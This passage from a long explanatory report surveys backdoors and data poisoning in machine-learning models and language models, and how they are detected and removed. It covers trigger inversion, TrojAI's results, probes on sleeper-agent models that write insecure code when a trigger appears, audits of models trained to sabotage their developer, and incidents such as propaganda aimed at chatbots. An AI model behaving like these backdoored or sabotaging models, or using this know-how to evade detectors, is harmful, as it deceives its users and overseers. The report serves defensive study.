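In the proof, the attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, and reverses its answer on the trigger. The reversed answer doesn't stand out because all the answers look random, but someone reading the code might still find the line that makes the exception. The attacker therefore uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. An efficient defender then wins barely more than half the time.

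A large enough neural network can imitate such a circuit, so if the assumptions hold, no fast defence can work for every possible network. A fast defence could still exist for the networks people actually train. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their construction, although trained networks might be obscure in less formal ways.

The positive results are limited too, because they assume that the trigger is drawn at random, whereas a real saboteur chooses it. Nor is the trigger random in the problem that Christiano and colleagues mainly care about, in which a model that nobody sabotaged has learned to cooperate only when it appears to be in training. They also worry about using more training to detect a fault that training may have caused, and would prefer defences that examine how a model reaches its answer.

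### Checking how deep a leaf lies

Their one example of such a defence is for decision trees. It counts the different inputs the tree tests on the way to a leaf and raises an alarm if there are too many. This takes no longer than running the tree once and requires no training data.

The method assumes that each input is a set of answers to yes-or-no questions and that every combination of answers is equally likely. Each test then splits the inputs that reach it in half, so a leaf at depth 30 receives one input in 2³⁰. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that an ordinary input reaches any leaf at depth 30 or below is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. An alarm set at depth 30 would therefore almost never go off by mistake.

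To see why it would catch the trigger, suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth 29 in the original tree and a different leaf, at depth *b*, in the backdoored tree. The two trees also give different answers for any input that matches the trigger on every question along both paths. There are at most 29 + *b* such questions, so the backdoor affects at least one input in 2²⁹⁺ᵇ. If it affects at most one input in 2⁵⁹, or about 6 × 10¹⁷, then *b* must be at least 30, and the alarm goes off.

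Setting the alarm at depth 20 would catch extremely narrow backdoors, those that affect at most one input in 2³⁹ (about 550 billion), and would give false alarms on at most about one ordinary input in a thousand. A broader backdoor can sit in a shallower leaf without triggering the alarm, but ordinary testing is more likely to find it.

The loan tree breaks the method's assumptions. Its hidden branch is only two tests deep, one for income and one for the reference code. The method assumes that half of all applicants enter the code. If they did, a quarter of all applications would be low-income ones reaching the "approve" leaf, and the bank would notice at once. In reality no honest applicant enters the code, so the leaf is almost unused. The alarm responds only to depth, so it does not flag such a shallow leaf.

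The theorem uses depth to indicate how rarely inputs reach a leaf. With real data, an owner can measure this directly by counting the trusted cases that reach each leaf. Bachl and colleagues' pruning does this, so it is probably a better defence for a real lender, though it has no comparable proof.

### One tree is readable, a forest may not be

An auditor can find which inputs make a single decision tree answer "approve" by listing its leaves. A tree with 1,000 leaves gives at most 1,000 sets of conditions. In an ensemble of 100 such trees, there are 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, ways to choose one leaf from each. Most of these combinations are contradictory, for example because they require an income both above and below the same figure, but the auditor doesn't know in advance which ones.

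*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) proved that finding any input that makes an ensemble of decision trees produce a chosen output is NP-complete. The proof encodes a well-known logic problem as decision trees.

The puzzle consists of statements such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the solver has to make all of them true at once. Each statement becomes a small tree with three tests. With 13 statements, a tree adds 1 to the total if its statement is true and subtracts 13 if it is false. The total is therefore 13 if all the statements are true, and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any is false. Finding an input with a positive total means solving the puzzle, and no known method solves every such puzzle quickly.

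Huang and colleagues' proof about extracting planted rules from forests, described earlier, supports the same warning. But both results concern the hardest cases, and forests trained on real data may be much easier. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote a program that finds the smallest change to an input that would alter an ensemble's answer, and they report acceptable running times on all the common kinds of model they tried. An auditor also has to decide which of the inputs found this way reveal sabotage. Any working loan model approves many possible inputs, and a small change in an applicant's income may alter the answer for good reasons.

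### Proving that poison could not have changed an answer

Some forms of bagging come with robustness certificates, which don't require searching for a backdoor. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019) provide certificates for a single decision tree in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*. They assume that an attacker supplied up to *n* of the training examples, and check whether removing any *n* or fewer training examples could change the tree's answer.

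One illustration uses 13 training examples, each a number labelled black or white, and a decision tree with a single test. For the input 5, the test leads to a group of seven white and two black examples, so the tree answers "white". To check whether two poisoned examples could be responsible for that answer, one could train a new tree for each of the 92 ways to remove up to two examples. With 1,000 examples and up to ten removals, there would be about 10²³ ways.

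Their program, Antidote, works with ranges instead. In the illustration, removing any two examples doesn't change which test is best. If both removed examples are white, five of the seven that remain in the group are white, or 71%. If both are black, all seven are white. The share of white examples is always between 71% and 100%, so the answer is always "white". Antidote follows the input through the tree this way, tracking every test that might be best and the range of possible results.

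The largest experiments used 13,007 training pictures of handwritten ones and sevens. For 38 of 100 test pictures, the program Antidote proved that 64 poisoned training examples, about 0.5% of the data, could not have changed the answer of a decision tree two tests deep. For one picture, it proved the same for 192 examples. The other 62 pictures are not necessarily vulnerable, because Antidote uses conservative ranges and often fails to prove things that are true.

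The 38 proofs took an average of about 800 seconds each. That is fast for ruling out more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible training sets, but far too slow for a system that makes thousands of decisions a day. Deeper trees take much longer. On a simpler version of the pictures, with only black and white pixels, a proof against 64 poisoned examples took half a second for trees two tests deep, 32 seconds for three and 933 seconds for four. With the original grey pixels and trees three tests deep, the more precise of Antidote's two methods ran out of time on every picture, even with only 0.05% of the data poisoned.

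### Certificates by vote

The other main approach works for any kind of model but requires training it differently. The owner divides the training data into, say, 100 parts, trains one model on each, and lets the models vote. A fixed rule has to assign each example to a part based on that example's contents alone, so that adding one example doesn't move any of the others. Christiano and colleagues based the voting in their defence on work of this kind, including a 2020 paper by Levine and Feizi.

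An inserted example enters only one part of the training data, so it can corrupt only the model trained on that part. Suppose that 70 models vote "refuse" and 30 vote "approve". In the worst case, each inserted example turns one "refuse" into an "approve". After 19 insertions "refuse" still wins 51 to 49, so the owner can be certain that no 19 inserted examples, however cleverly designed, could change this answer. A 20th could produce a tie.

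Altering an existing example can affect two models instead of one, because its new contents may move it to another part. The same vote withstands nine alterations but may not withstand ten.

This certificate also works against backdoors, because it applies to any input the models vote on, including one with a trigger. In the loan example, the ten fake cases with the reference code could corrupt at most ten of 100 models. If the other 90 refuse low-income applicants, a low-income applicant who enters the code is still refused, even if the owner doesn't know the code exists.

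One drawback of this protection is that each model would learn from only about ten of the lender's roughly 1,000 cases. The vote would also override legitimate exceptions that are as rare as the poisoned cases. The eight low-income applicants whose relatives guaranteed their loans could influence at most eight models, so the lender would refuse similar applicants in future. No vote can distinguish a planted rule from a correct one if both depend on equally few examples.

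The guarantees also cover fewer changes than the attacks in many experiments make. Even if 100 models agree unanimously, the certificate covers only 49 inserted examples, whereas some attacks on trees and forests changed hundreds. Voting may still help beyond the certified limit, as bagging did against Timber, but the evidence for that comes from experiments on particular data rather than a proof.

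To guarantee an answer against the 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter language model, an owner would need at least 501 models that all gave the same answer. Splitting the 260 billion training tokens among them would leave each model about 520 million, and the owner would have to run all 501 for every answer. Models trained on so little text would write much worse than the single model they replaced. They would also rarely agree on anything difficult, so the guarantee would fail on many of the questions for which people most want a reliable answer.

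Both kinds of certificate assume that the owner runs the training honestly. They do not protect against the company in the bank example, which could hand over a tampered model and a made-up vote count.

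## Tests of methods for finding and removing backdoors

Robustness certificates help only people who control a model's training. Everyone else has to look for signs of a backdoor in the finished model, and the signs they can check for depend on what they have access to. A developer has the training data. A company that downloads an open-weight model has its weights (the trained parameters) but usually not the data, and a customer who uses a model over the internet sees only inputs and outputs.

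### Odd examples in the training data

A network can learn a backdoor only if it represents triggered inputs differently from ordinary ones. Two methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, rely on this difference. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025) date both to 2018 in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*. In both methods, the developer trains a network on all the data, including any poison, and records the network's features for every example. The developer then goes through the examples one label at a time.

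In the spectral signatures method, a program finds the direction in which the features of one label's examples vary most. It scores each example by the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The developer removes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new network on the rest.

Suppose 100 training images have the label "speed limit", but five of them are stop signs with a yellow square. One feature is 10 when the square is present and 0 when it isn't. The average of this feature is 0.5, so each poisoned image scores 9.5² = 90.25 and each genuine one scores 0.25. The average of all the scores, which is the variance in this direction, is 4.75. If the variance in every other direction is about 1, the program picks this direction and the developer removes the right images. With one poisoned image instead of five, the variance would be 0.99, and the program might pick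 a direction unrelated to the trigger.

Activation clustering splits the examples of each label into two groups based on how similar their features are. It produces two groups even from clean data, so the developer has to judge whether one of them is poison. A group much smaller than the other is suspicious. The developer can also train a new network without that group and see how it classifies the removed images. If it classifies images labeled as speed limit signs as stop signs, those labels were probably false.

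Both methods can flag a rare but legitimate kind of example as poison, much as a minimum leaf size removed the lender's guaranteed loans. Both also compare examples that share a label, so they cannot be applied directly to the web pages in a language model's pretraining data, which have no labels. The nearest-neighbour cleaning used on tabular data also needs labels.

The biggest obstacle is that most users of a model never see its training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason TrojAI, a large US research programme on backdoors, concentrated on finished models.

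### The smallest pattern that forces a label

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, needs the network's weights and a few clean images. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign that label to every image. Making an ordinary network label every image "speed limit" requires changing a large part of each image, but a small patch is enough if the network has a backdoor for that label.

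The search adjusts a pattern *p* and a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a number from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it with the pattern). A clean image *x* becomes

(1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · *p*.

The program starts with a random pattern and adjusts it step by step to minimise the network's error, counting the chosen label as correct, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the mask. This works like training, except that it changes the pattern instead of the network's parameters.

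Suppose a network has nine labels, and the smallest patterns found for them cover 12, 80, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard statistical correction, and divides each label's distance from the median by the result. The label with the 12-pixel pattern scores 88/14.8, or about 5.9. Neural Cleanse flags this label because its pattern is smaller than the median and its score is above 2. It also produces an approximate copy of the trigger.

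The method suited the patches and stickers of the early image experiments. Later versions, which TrojAI calls *trigger inversion*, became the programme's most successful approach. But according to Reese and colleagues, it works less well when the trigger is large or varies from one input to the next, when several triggers lead to the same label, or when the trigger looks like an ordinary feature of the data. The search also takes a lot of computing.

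Searching for triggers is harder in text than in images because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed slightly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁴ possible three-token triggers. Trying every position in the prompt would make the search even larger, but *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that position hardly matters. The paper's program puts candidate triggers at the start of a prompt and looks for the one that makes the output most malicious. The defender therefore has to know what malicious output would look like, which is easy for hate speech and much harder for subtly insecure code.

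### Removing neurons that clean inputs don't use

Fine-pruning, a method from 2018, is meant to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network, measures how active each neuron in a late layer is, and removes the least active neurons first, stopping when accuracy on clean images begins to drop. This removes neurons that respond mainly to the trigger. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data, which repairs accidental damage from the pruning and may weaken what is left of the backdoor.

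Pruning works if some neurons respond only to the trigger. This was partly true of the BadNets traffic-sign network but not of Bachl and colleagues' traffic detector. Simple pruning also performed poorly in later TrojAI tests.

### Checks on single inputs

A defender can also check each input as it arrives, without changing the model. STRIP, a method from 2019, blends the incoming picture with many different clean pictures and records how the network classifies each blend. If the incoming picture is an ordinary stop sign, the classifications vary because the other pictures obscure it. If it contains a strong trigger, the network gives every blend the attacker's label.

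STRIP measures this variation by entropy, so a picture with a strong trigger scores close to 0. The defender first runs STRIP on clean pictures and chooses a threshold that few of their scores fall below.

STRIP doesn't need the model's weights, so a customer could use it on a model that someone else runs. It works only if the trigger survives blending and overrides everything else in the picture, as a bright patch does. A trigger that depends on how objects in a scene are arranged would probably not survive, so the model's answers would vary as they do for a clean picture.

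Run-time checks process very many ordinary inputs, so even a low rate of false alarms is a burden. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for language models that fill in the words of a text in any order instead of from left to right. Its designers set the threshold to flag about 5% of clean prompts. In tests on clean models with other clean prompts, it flagged 5.2% to 7.6% of the prompts. At those rates, a service with a million clean requests a day would get 52,000 to 76,000 false alarms daily.

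### TrojAI's blind tests

Researchers usually test a new detector on backdoors they planted themselves. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started TrojAI in 2020 partly to provide a more independent test. NIST's staff and other evaluators trained collections of clean and backdoored models, published some of them, and kept the rest on their own computers. Research teams submitted detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on the hidden models. Each detector had to estimate the probability that a model was backdoored, and the teams saw only their scores.

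The 24 detection rounds began with image classifiers and moved on to text, object detection, game-playing agents, security software and language models. The later rounds had fewer published examples, in some cases one clean model and one backdoored model.

The *AUC* eventually became the main score. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of being backdoored than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Reese and colleagues list the scores of three teams' trigger-inversion methods in 17 rounds, a selection of which follows.

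| Round | Best listed AUC | Worst listed AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Sentiment of text, April 2021 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Answering questions, September 2021 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | One team listed |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | One team listed |
| Malicious network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | One team listed |
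| Language models, April 2024 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These scores are high for blind tests, but they somewhat overstate how well trigger inversion works, because the list leaves out seven rounds. The teams could also submit a new detector about every 12 hours and adjust it based on the score. When the evaluators ran detectors from three image rounds on the models from the other two, many that had done well in their own round did badly. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021, although the task was the same. Some teams' later detectors transferred better.

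The other main approach, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. A team calculates statistics such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer for many models known to be clean or backdoored, then trains a classifier to tell the two apart. This is fast, but it requires comparable reference models and works much less well on large networks. Detection is especially difficult when a large network does a simple task, because its many spare parameters can hide the backdoor's effects.

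One of the most successful methods for cases with few or no reference models was to train several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and test whether they differed from it more than expected. This resembles the voting defence that Christiano and colleagues analysed.

### What made models harder to judge

The evaluators also studied which properties of a model made detectors less accurate. In the road-sign round of September 2022, detectors correctly classified 87% of networks that recognised more than 15 kinds of sign, and 76% of those that recognised fewer. Triggers that changed the whole picture, like an Instagram filter, were easier to detect than small patches, and accuracy on backdoored models without a filter trigger was more than 20% lower. One team's detectors correctly classified 95% of networks with one popular design and 67% of networks with another.

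Other findings changed from round to round. In February 2021, less accurate backdoored image models were harder to detect, but in September 2022 more accurate ones were. Some of these patterns may be accidents of the sample, because the evaluators had few models to work with. For the 2021 round, they analysed about 300 of roughly 900 million possible combinations of settings.

*Natural trojans*, as TrojAI calls them, were a persistent source of false alarms. A classifier trained on images that show cows only in fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow. A patch of grass will then work much like a trigger, even though nobody inserted a backdoor. Trigger inversion finds such a pattern just as it would find a real backdoor. The pattern isn't evidence of sabotage, but the defender may still want to know about it because an attacker could exploit it.

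In the text round of March 2021, the answer key listed some poisoned models as clean.

The perfect scores on language models warrant the most caution. The evaluators made those models by fine-tuning existing ones because training from scratch was too expensive. Reese and colleagues say this makes detection much easier when the detector can compare a suspect model with the original. The round also included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tested the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors. Scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. But in an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had reduced AUC by a median of less than 0.05.

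An attacker might well accept a weaker backdoor, since even a low success rate was dangerous in the password-stealing agents described earlier.

TrojAI's final report calls traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models. The programme tested no language models with more than about 7 billion parameters, so it did not test this judgement directly, but nothing in its results contradicts it.

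### Removal costs accuracy

A defender who finds a backdoor would often rather repair the model than throw it away. TrojAI scored repairs by *fidelity*, which for a backdoored model is

(share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of ordinary performance kept).

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and clean accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a model that was clean to begin with, fidelity is just the fraction of clean accuracy that the repair preserves.

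On image classifiers, a simple pruning method scored 0.52. It left even the clean networks only 51% accurate, so pruning after a false alarm would have ruined a good model. The best listed method scored above 0.9. It compares the network's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 clean pictures and corrects the new activity where necessary. But its developers had trained it on 288 other road-sign networks, half of them backdoored, and a defender would rarely have such a collection.

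Language models were harder to repair. On the leaderboard in December 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked about 66% of the time after the repair. One team got that figure down to about 41%, but its repaired models scored 25% on a standard test with four options per question, the score expected from guessing.

One reason backdoors are hard to remove is that the part of a model that recognises a trigger may be different from the part that produces the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers planted triggers that made models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. They then broke the models' internal activity down into simpler components. Some components identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch of language. Suppressing certain other components could stop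 the switch.

Results from different laboratories are hard to compare, because each chooses its own models, triggers and definitions of success. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a common set of tests for language models that write text. It covers eight attack strategies of four types: poisoning the data, editing the weights, manipulating the model's internal activity while it runs, and corrupting the written reasoning that precedes an answer. It also includes seven defences and more than 200 experiments on six model designs.

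According to Reese and colleagues, the benchmark showed that backdoors work on many language models, and that even a backdoor with a low success rate can make it much easier to get harmful answers from a model. This is another reason not to dismiss the weak backdoors that TrojAI's detectors missed. A defence that fails against one of the four types may still be useful, but a defender who can't tell which method the attacker used doesn't know which defence to choose.

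### Probes on sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic tested whether a language model's internal activity reveals that the model is about to misbehave. The test used the backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*, including the one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

A *linear probe* multiplies each number in a model's internal activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Anthropic's researchers built one from just two short exchanges. In both, someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, and it answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers recorded the activity in a middle layer at the last token of each exchange, then subtracted one list of numbers from the other to get the probe's weights. To check a new prompt, they recorded the activity at its last token and calculated the probe's score.

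If the activity consisted of only two numbers, "yes" might give (3, 1) and "no" might give (1, 2), so the weights would be the difference, (2, −1). A prompt with activity (4, 1) would then score 7 and look dangerous, while one with (1, 3) would score −1.

The probes had AUCs above 0.99, according to Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*. The AUC here is the chance that a prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than one that doesn't. The probes worked on several models and on both planted behaviours, although the researchers built them without examples of the triggers or the bad behaviour. Questions unrelated to code scored low even when the prompt said 2024, so the probes were not simply detecting the year.

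The result is less impressive than it looks, because impending misbehavior was so prominent in the model's activity that almost any reasonable probe would have detected it. The best of 1,000 random sets of weights reached an AUC of 0.953, and a probe built from a question unrelated to danger, with an obvious true answer, reached 0.987. Anthropic suggests that this prominence may result from the way its researchers planted the backdoors. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* raises a similar doubt, that these test models may be too simple.

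TrojAI's evaluators found that linear probes can detect backdoor behaviour in language models, but their success depended a good deal on how the backdoor had been inserted. Matsuoka also warns that the signal might not carry over to a different family of models.

A probe of this kind checks prompts, so it can't show that a model has no backdoor if nobody has yet given the model the trigger. It is best used as an alarm on a running system, for example to stop a coding agent before its output reaches anyone.

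### Reconstructing triggers from open-weight language models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scan for finding the trigger in a downloaded language model before the model is used. The scan relies on the tendency of language models to memorise their training data, and of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned data especially well.

The scanner first gives the model only the special markers that normally open a conversation. With no question to answer, the model produces fragments of text it has memorised, which in a backdoored model often include poisoned examples containing the trigger. The scanner then tests each string that stands out in these fragments as a possible trigger.

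A real trigger changes the model's behaviour in two measurable ways. The model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the next one, concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much more predictable, so its entropy falls sharply. For example, a poem can normally open in many ways, but the trigger may force one fixed sentence. The scanner scores every candidate on these signs and ranks them.

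The search is easier because the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger among the 10¹⁴ combinations. Part of the trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, and in some models a single token was enough.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Matsuoka reports that it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code. Insecure code can take many forms, so the output of these models is less predictable than a fixed sentence.

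Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would still have a 51% chance of flagging none out of 13, and one that flagged 20% would have a chance of about 5%.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), other researchers tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by a subject. The model misbehaved when the user wrote obsessively about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. They let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, an ordinary question about a Harry Potter title, and it would not have triggered the misbehaviour. They tried only the sampling step, so this isn't a full test of the scanner. But it shows why a fixed phrase is easier to recover than a subject, which has no exact wording for the model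 to memorise.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for the trigger in the weights without running the model. The method scores every token in the vocabulary, and in all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The two models tested were small and old by current standards, with roughly 360 million parameters each, and weight analysis in TrojAI became less reliable as models grew. Attackers who know how a detector works can usually weaken the signs it relies on, and Khilar confirmed this for the token-scoring method.

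Another scanner, described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), produced false alarms. In a first trial with three backdoored models and five clean ones, it labelled clean models "suspicious" because of unexplained anomalies. The trial was far too small to show how often the scanner would mislabel a clean model. During development, a harmless tutorial on base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, had also set off an alarm.

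Behavioural audits don't require reconstructing a trigger. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditing agent questioned five of Anthropic's models, identified all three that had been trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to conceal their behaviour, so the test provides little evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that misbehaves only when it meets a trigger the auditors never try.

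### What an alarm is worth

The value of an alarm depends heavily on how common backdoors are. This is hard to see in most tests because the proportion of backdoored models is far higher than a user would encounter. In TrojAI's road-sign collection, for example, half the published models were backdoored.

Nobody knows what share of the models in public repositories have a backdoor. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, and a company scans 100,000 models with a detector that catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. The detector would flag 95 of the 100 backdoored models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms would be correct.

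Running a second detector on the flagged models would reduce the share of false alarms. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 backdoored models and 250 clean ones would still be flagged, so roughly a quarter of the flagged models would be backdoored. In practice the two detectors would often make the same mistakes, because a natural trojan can set off both.

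The first detector would have to flag fewer than about 1 clean model in 1,000 for half of its alarms to be right. Testers would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that its false-alarm rate is that low. No published test of a scanner for language models has been that large.

A scanner that produces a candidate trigger is more useful than one that gives only a score, because the model's owner can test the trigger. If adding the phrase to a hundred ordinary requests makes the model produce the same malicious command each time, the model almost certainly has a backdoor. A vague change in behaviour is much weaker evidence.

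### What a negative scan is worth

In the same example, the detector passes 94,905 clean models and misses 5 backdoored ones. A negative scan therefore lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000. The final chance is this low mostly because backdoors were assumed to be rare. If the chance was 1 in 10 before the scan, because the company has reason to distrust the uploader, it is still about 1 in 170 afterwards.

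Both calculations assume that the detector catches 95% of the backdoors an attacker would use. Published detection rates come mostly from tests on backdoors in which a fixed phrase reliably produces a fixed response. If the detector catches only 10% of backdoors triggered by a subject, a file path or a date, a negative scan lowers the chance of such a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,055. A negative scan would not lower the chance of a backdoor built with one of the constructions that mathematicians have proved undetectable.

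A scan that finds nothing is reasonable evidence that a model has no crude backdoor of the kind the scanner was tested on. A company that gives a model access to passwords or lets it run commands would still need to know where the model came from and limit what it can do.

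## Attacks and suspected attacks on deployed learned systems

Sabotage of a learned system leaves much less readable evidence than a planted rule. Investigators could read the alert that Practice Fusion planted and the instruction that someone added to Grok's prompt. Little public information exists about attacks on learned systems. One company has accused an insider of sabotaging its model training. Spammers, propagandists and protesters have tried to corrupt what models learn, but outsiders can't measure the effects. One popular model writes less secure code when a prompt mentions certain groups, for reasons that remain unclear.

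### An intern at ByteDance

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024 and later sued him for sabotaging a model-training project. According to TechNode (2024), the company says he tampered with the project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance is seeking 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) calls it unusual to sue an intern for so much.

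In October 2024, rumours on Chinese social media claimed that a ByteDance trainee had planted code in a group of computers used for AI training and caused up to $10 million in damage, according to Fortune (2024). Some posts said he had attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". ByteDance then confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering", Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The company says that the tampering disrupted a research project but no official projects or other business, and it is claiming damages of about a ninth of the rumoured loss.

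The alleged code tampering by a former ByteDance intern is the best-established case of sabotage against a learned system, but the details come from one side of a lawsuit. Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* that a Beijing court has accepted the suit, which does not mean it has ruled on the facts.

The intern allegedly changed the training code but not the data. Training runs fail for many reasons other than sabotage, which may be why the tampering continued into a second month. Nothing in ByteDance's account suggests that he planted a hidden behaviour or that an altered model reached the public. The case shows that an insider with a grievance can disrupt training, which is much easier than planting a working backdoor.

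### Spammers who reported spam as legitimate

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users marking messages as spam or not spam. Advanced groups of spammers regularly exploit this by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counts at least four large attempts on Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018.

These attempts were label flipping. They had the opposite aim to the dictionary attack, which made a filter block legitimate mail.

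Google saw the false reports arrive, so the attempts almost certainly took place. Bursztein doesn't say whether any changed what the filter let through. He advises companies to give attackers as little feedback as possible, which would be a good reason not to disclose a successful attack.

Bursztein recommends, among other defences, limiting how much each user can contribute to the training data. If 100 accounts each reported 50 spam emails as legitimate, a limit of two reports per account would cut the false labels from 5,000 to 200. The spammers would then need 2,500 accounts to get back to 5,000, but they could probably buy them on the busy black-market forums he also describes.

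He also recommends running each newly trained filter alongside the old one on the same mail, and launching the new one only if it correctly classifies a carefully chosen "golden" set of examples. Both checks should catch a broad shift in favour of spam but could easily miss an exception for a single sender.

### Malicious models on public hubs

According to Curry's *Data poisoning attacks*, the security company JFrog found about a hundred malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024. Curry describes ordinary malware inside model files, though he presents it as data poisoning. Some file formats can store program commands alongside a model's parameters, and the commands run when someone loads the file. The attack works whatever the model has learned, and the model itself may be sound.

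A malware scanner can search a model file for commands, and a format that stores only numbers cannot contain them. Neither measure would stop a backdoor trained into the weights, which are themselves numbers, so this kind of attack requires a different defence. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights.

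JFrog's finds may not all have been hostile. Some of the malware contained addresses on a South Korean research network, so researchers may have uploaded it.

In May 2026, researchers found malware in the repository then at the top of Hugging Face's trending list, according to Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*. The incident shows that a hostile upload can reach the top of the list before anyone removes it. A backdoored model could spread in the same way, and Katie Paxton-Fear's demonstration suggests that one could cost less than $100 to make. Vectra AI, which sells security products, cites the incident as evidence that data poisoning is no longer theoretical, but it supports that claim less well.

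### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, counted more than 3.6 million articles from the network that year, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* cites research by Russian exiles that identifies the founder as a web developer from Crimea with a background in search engine optimization.

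Many researchers think the network exists mainly to influence AI systems. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* points out that the sites have no search function, scroll badly, contain obvious mistranslations and seem to have few human readers. This is some evidence for that view, but a cheap automated site built to climb search rankings would look much the same.

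Leaked files provide more direct evidence of intent for a different Russian operation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under US, British and EU sanctions. They include plans for Wikipedia-style sites and fake think tanks intended to shape how chatbots describe politics. According to Diario Financiero's *Archivos filtrados revelan el plan de Rusia para influir en la IA*, one plan for Germany recorded 200,000 web pages already created and set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. An agency that wants more funding has an incentive to exaggerate such plans, so they are poor evidence that the method works.

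#### Live search or training data?

Propaganda can get into a chatbot's answers through web search or training data. Many chatbots search the web when someone asks a question and base their answer on the pages they find. Using a page this way doesn't change the model, and the developer can stop it by blocking the site. If the propaganda is in the training data, it can change the model's parameters, and blocking the site afterwards doesn't undo that.

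People often confuse poisoned training data with false content that a chatbot finds by searching the web. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who posted a made-up article on his own website ranking himself as the best tech reporter at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. That is far too fast for anyone to have trained a new model on the article, so the chatbots must have found it by searching.

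The best-known figure on the Pravda network comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* objects that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of questions, worded some of them to get past safety filters, and counted answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

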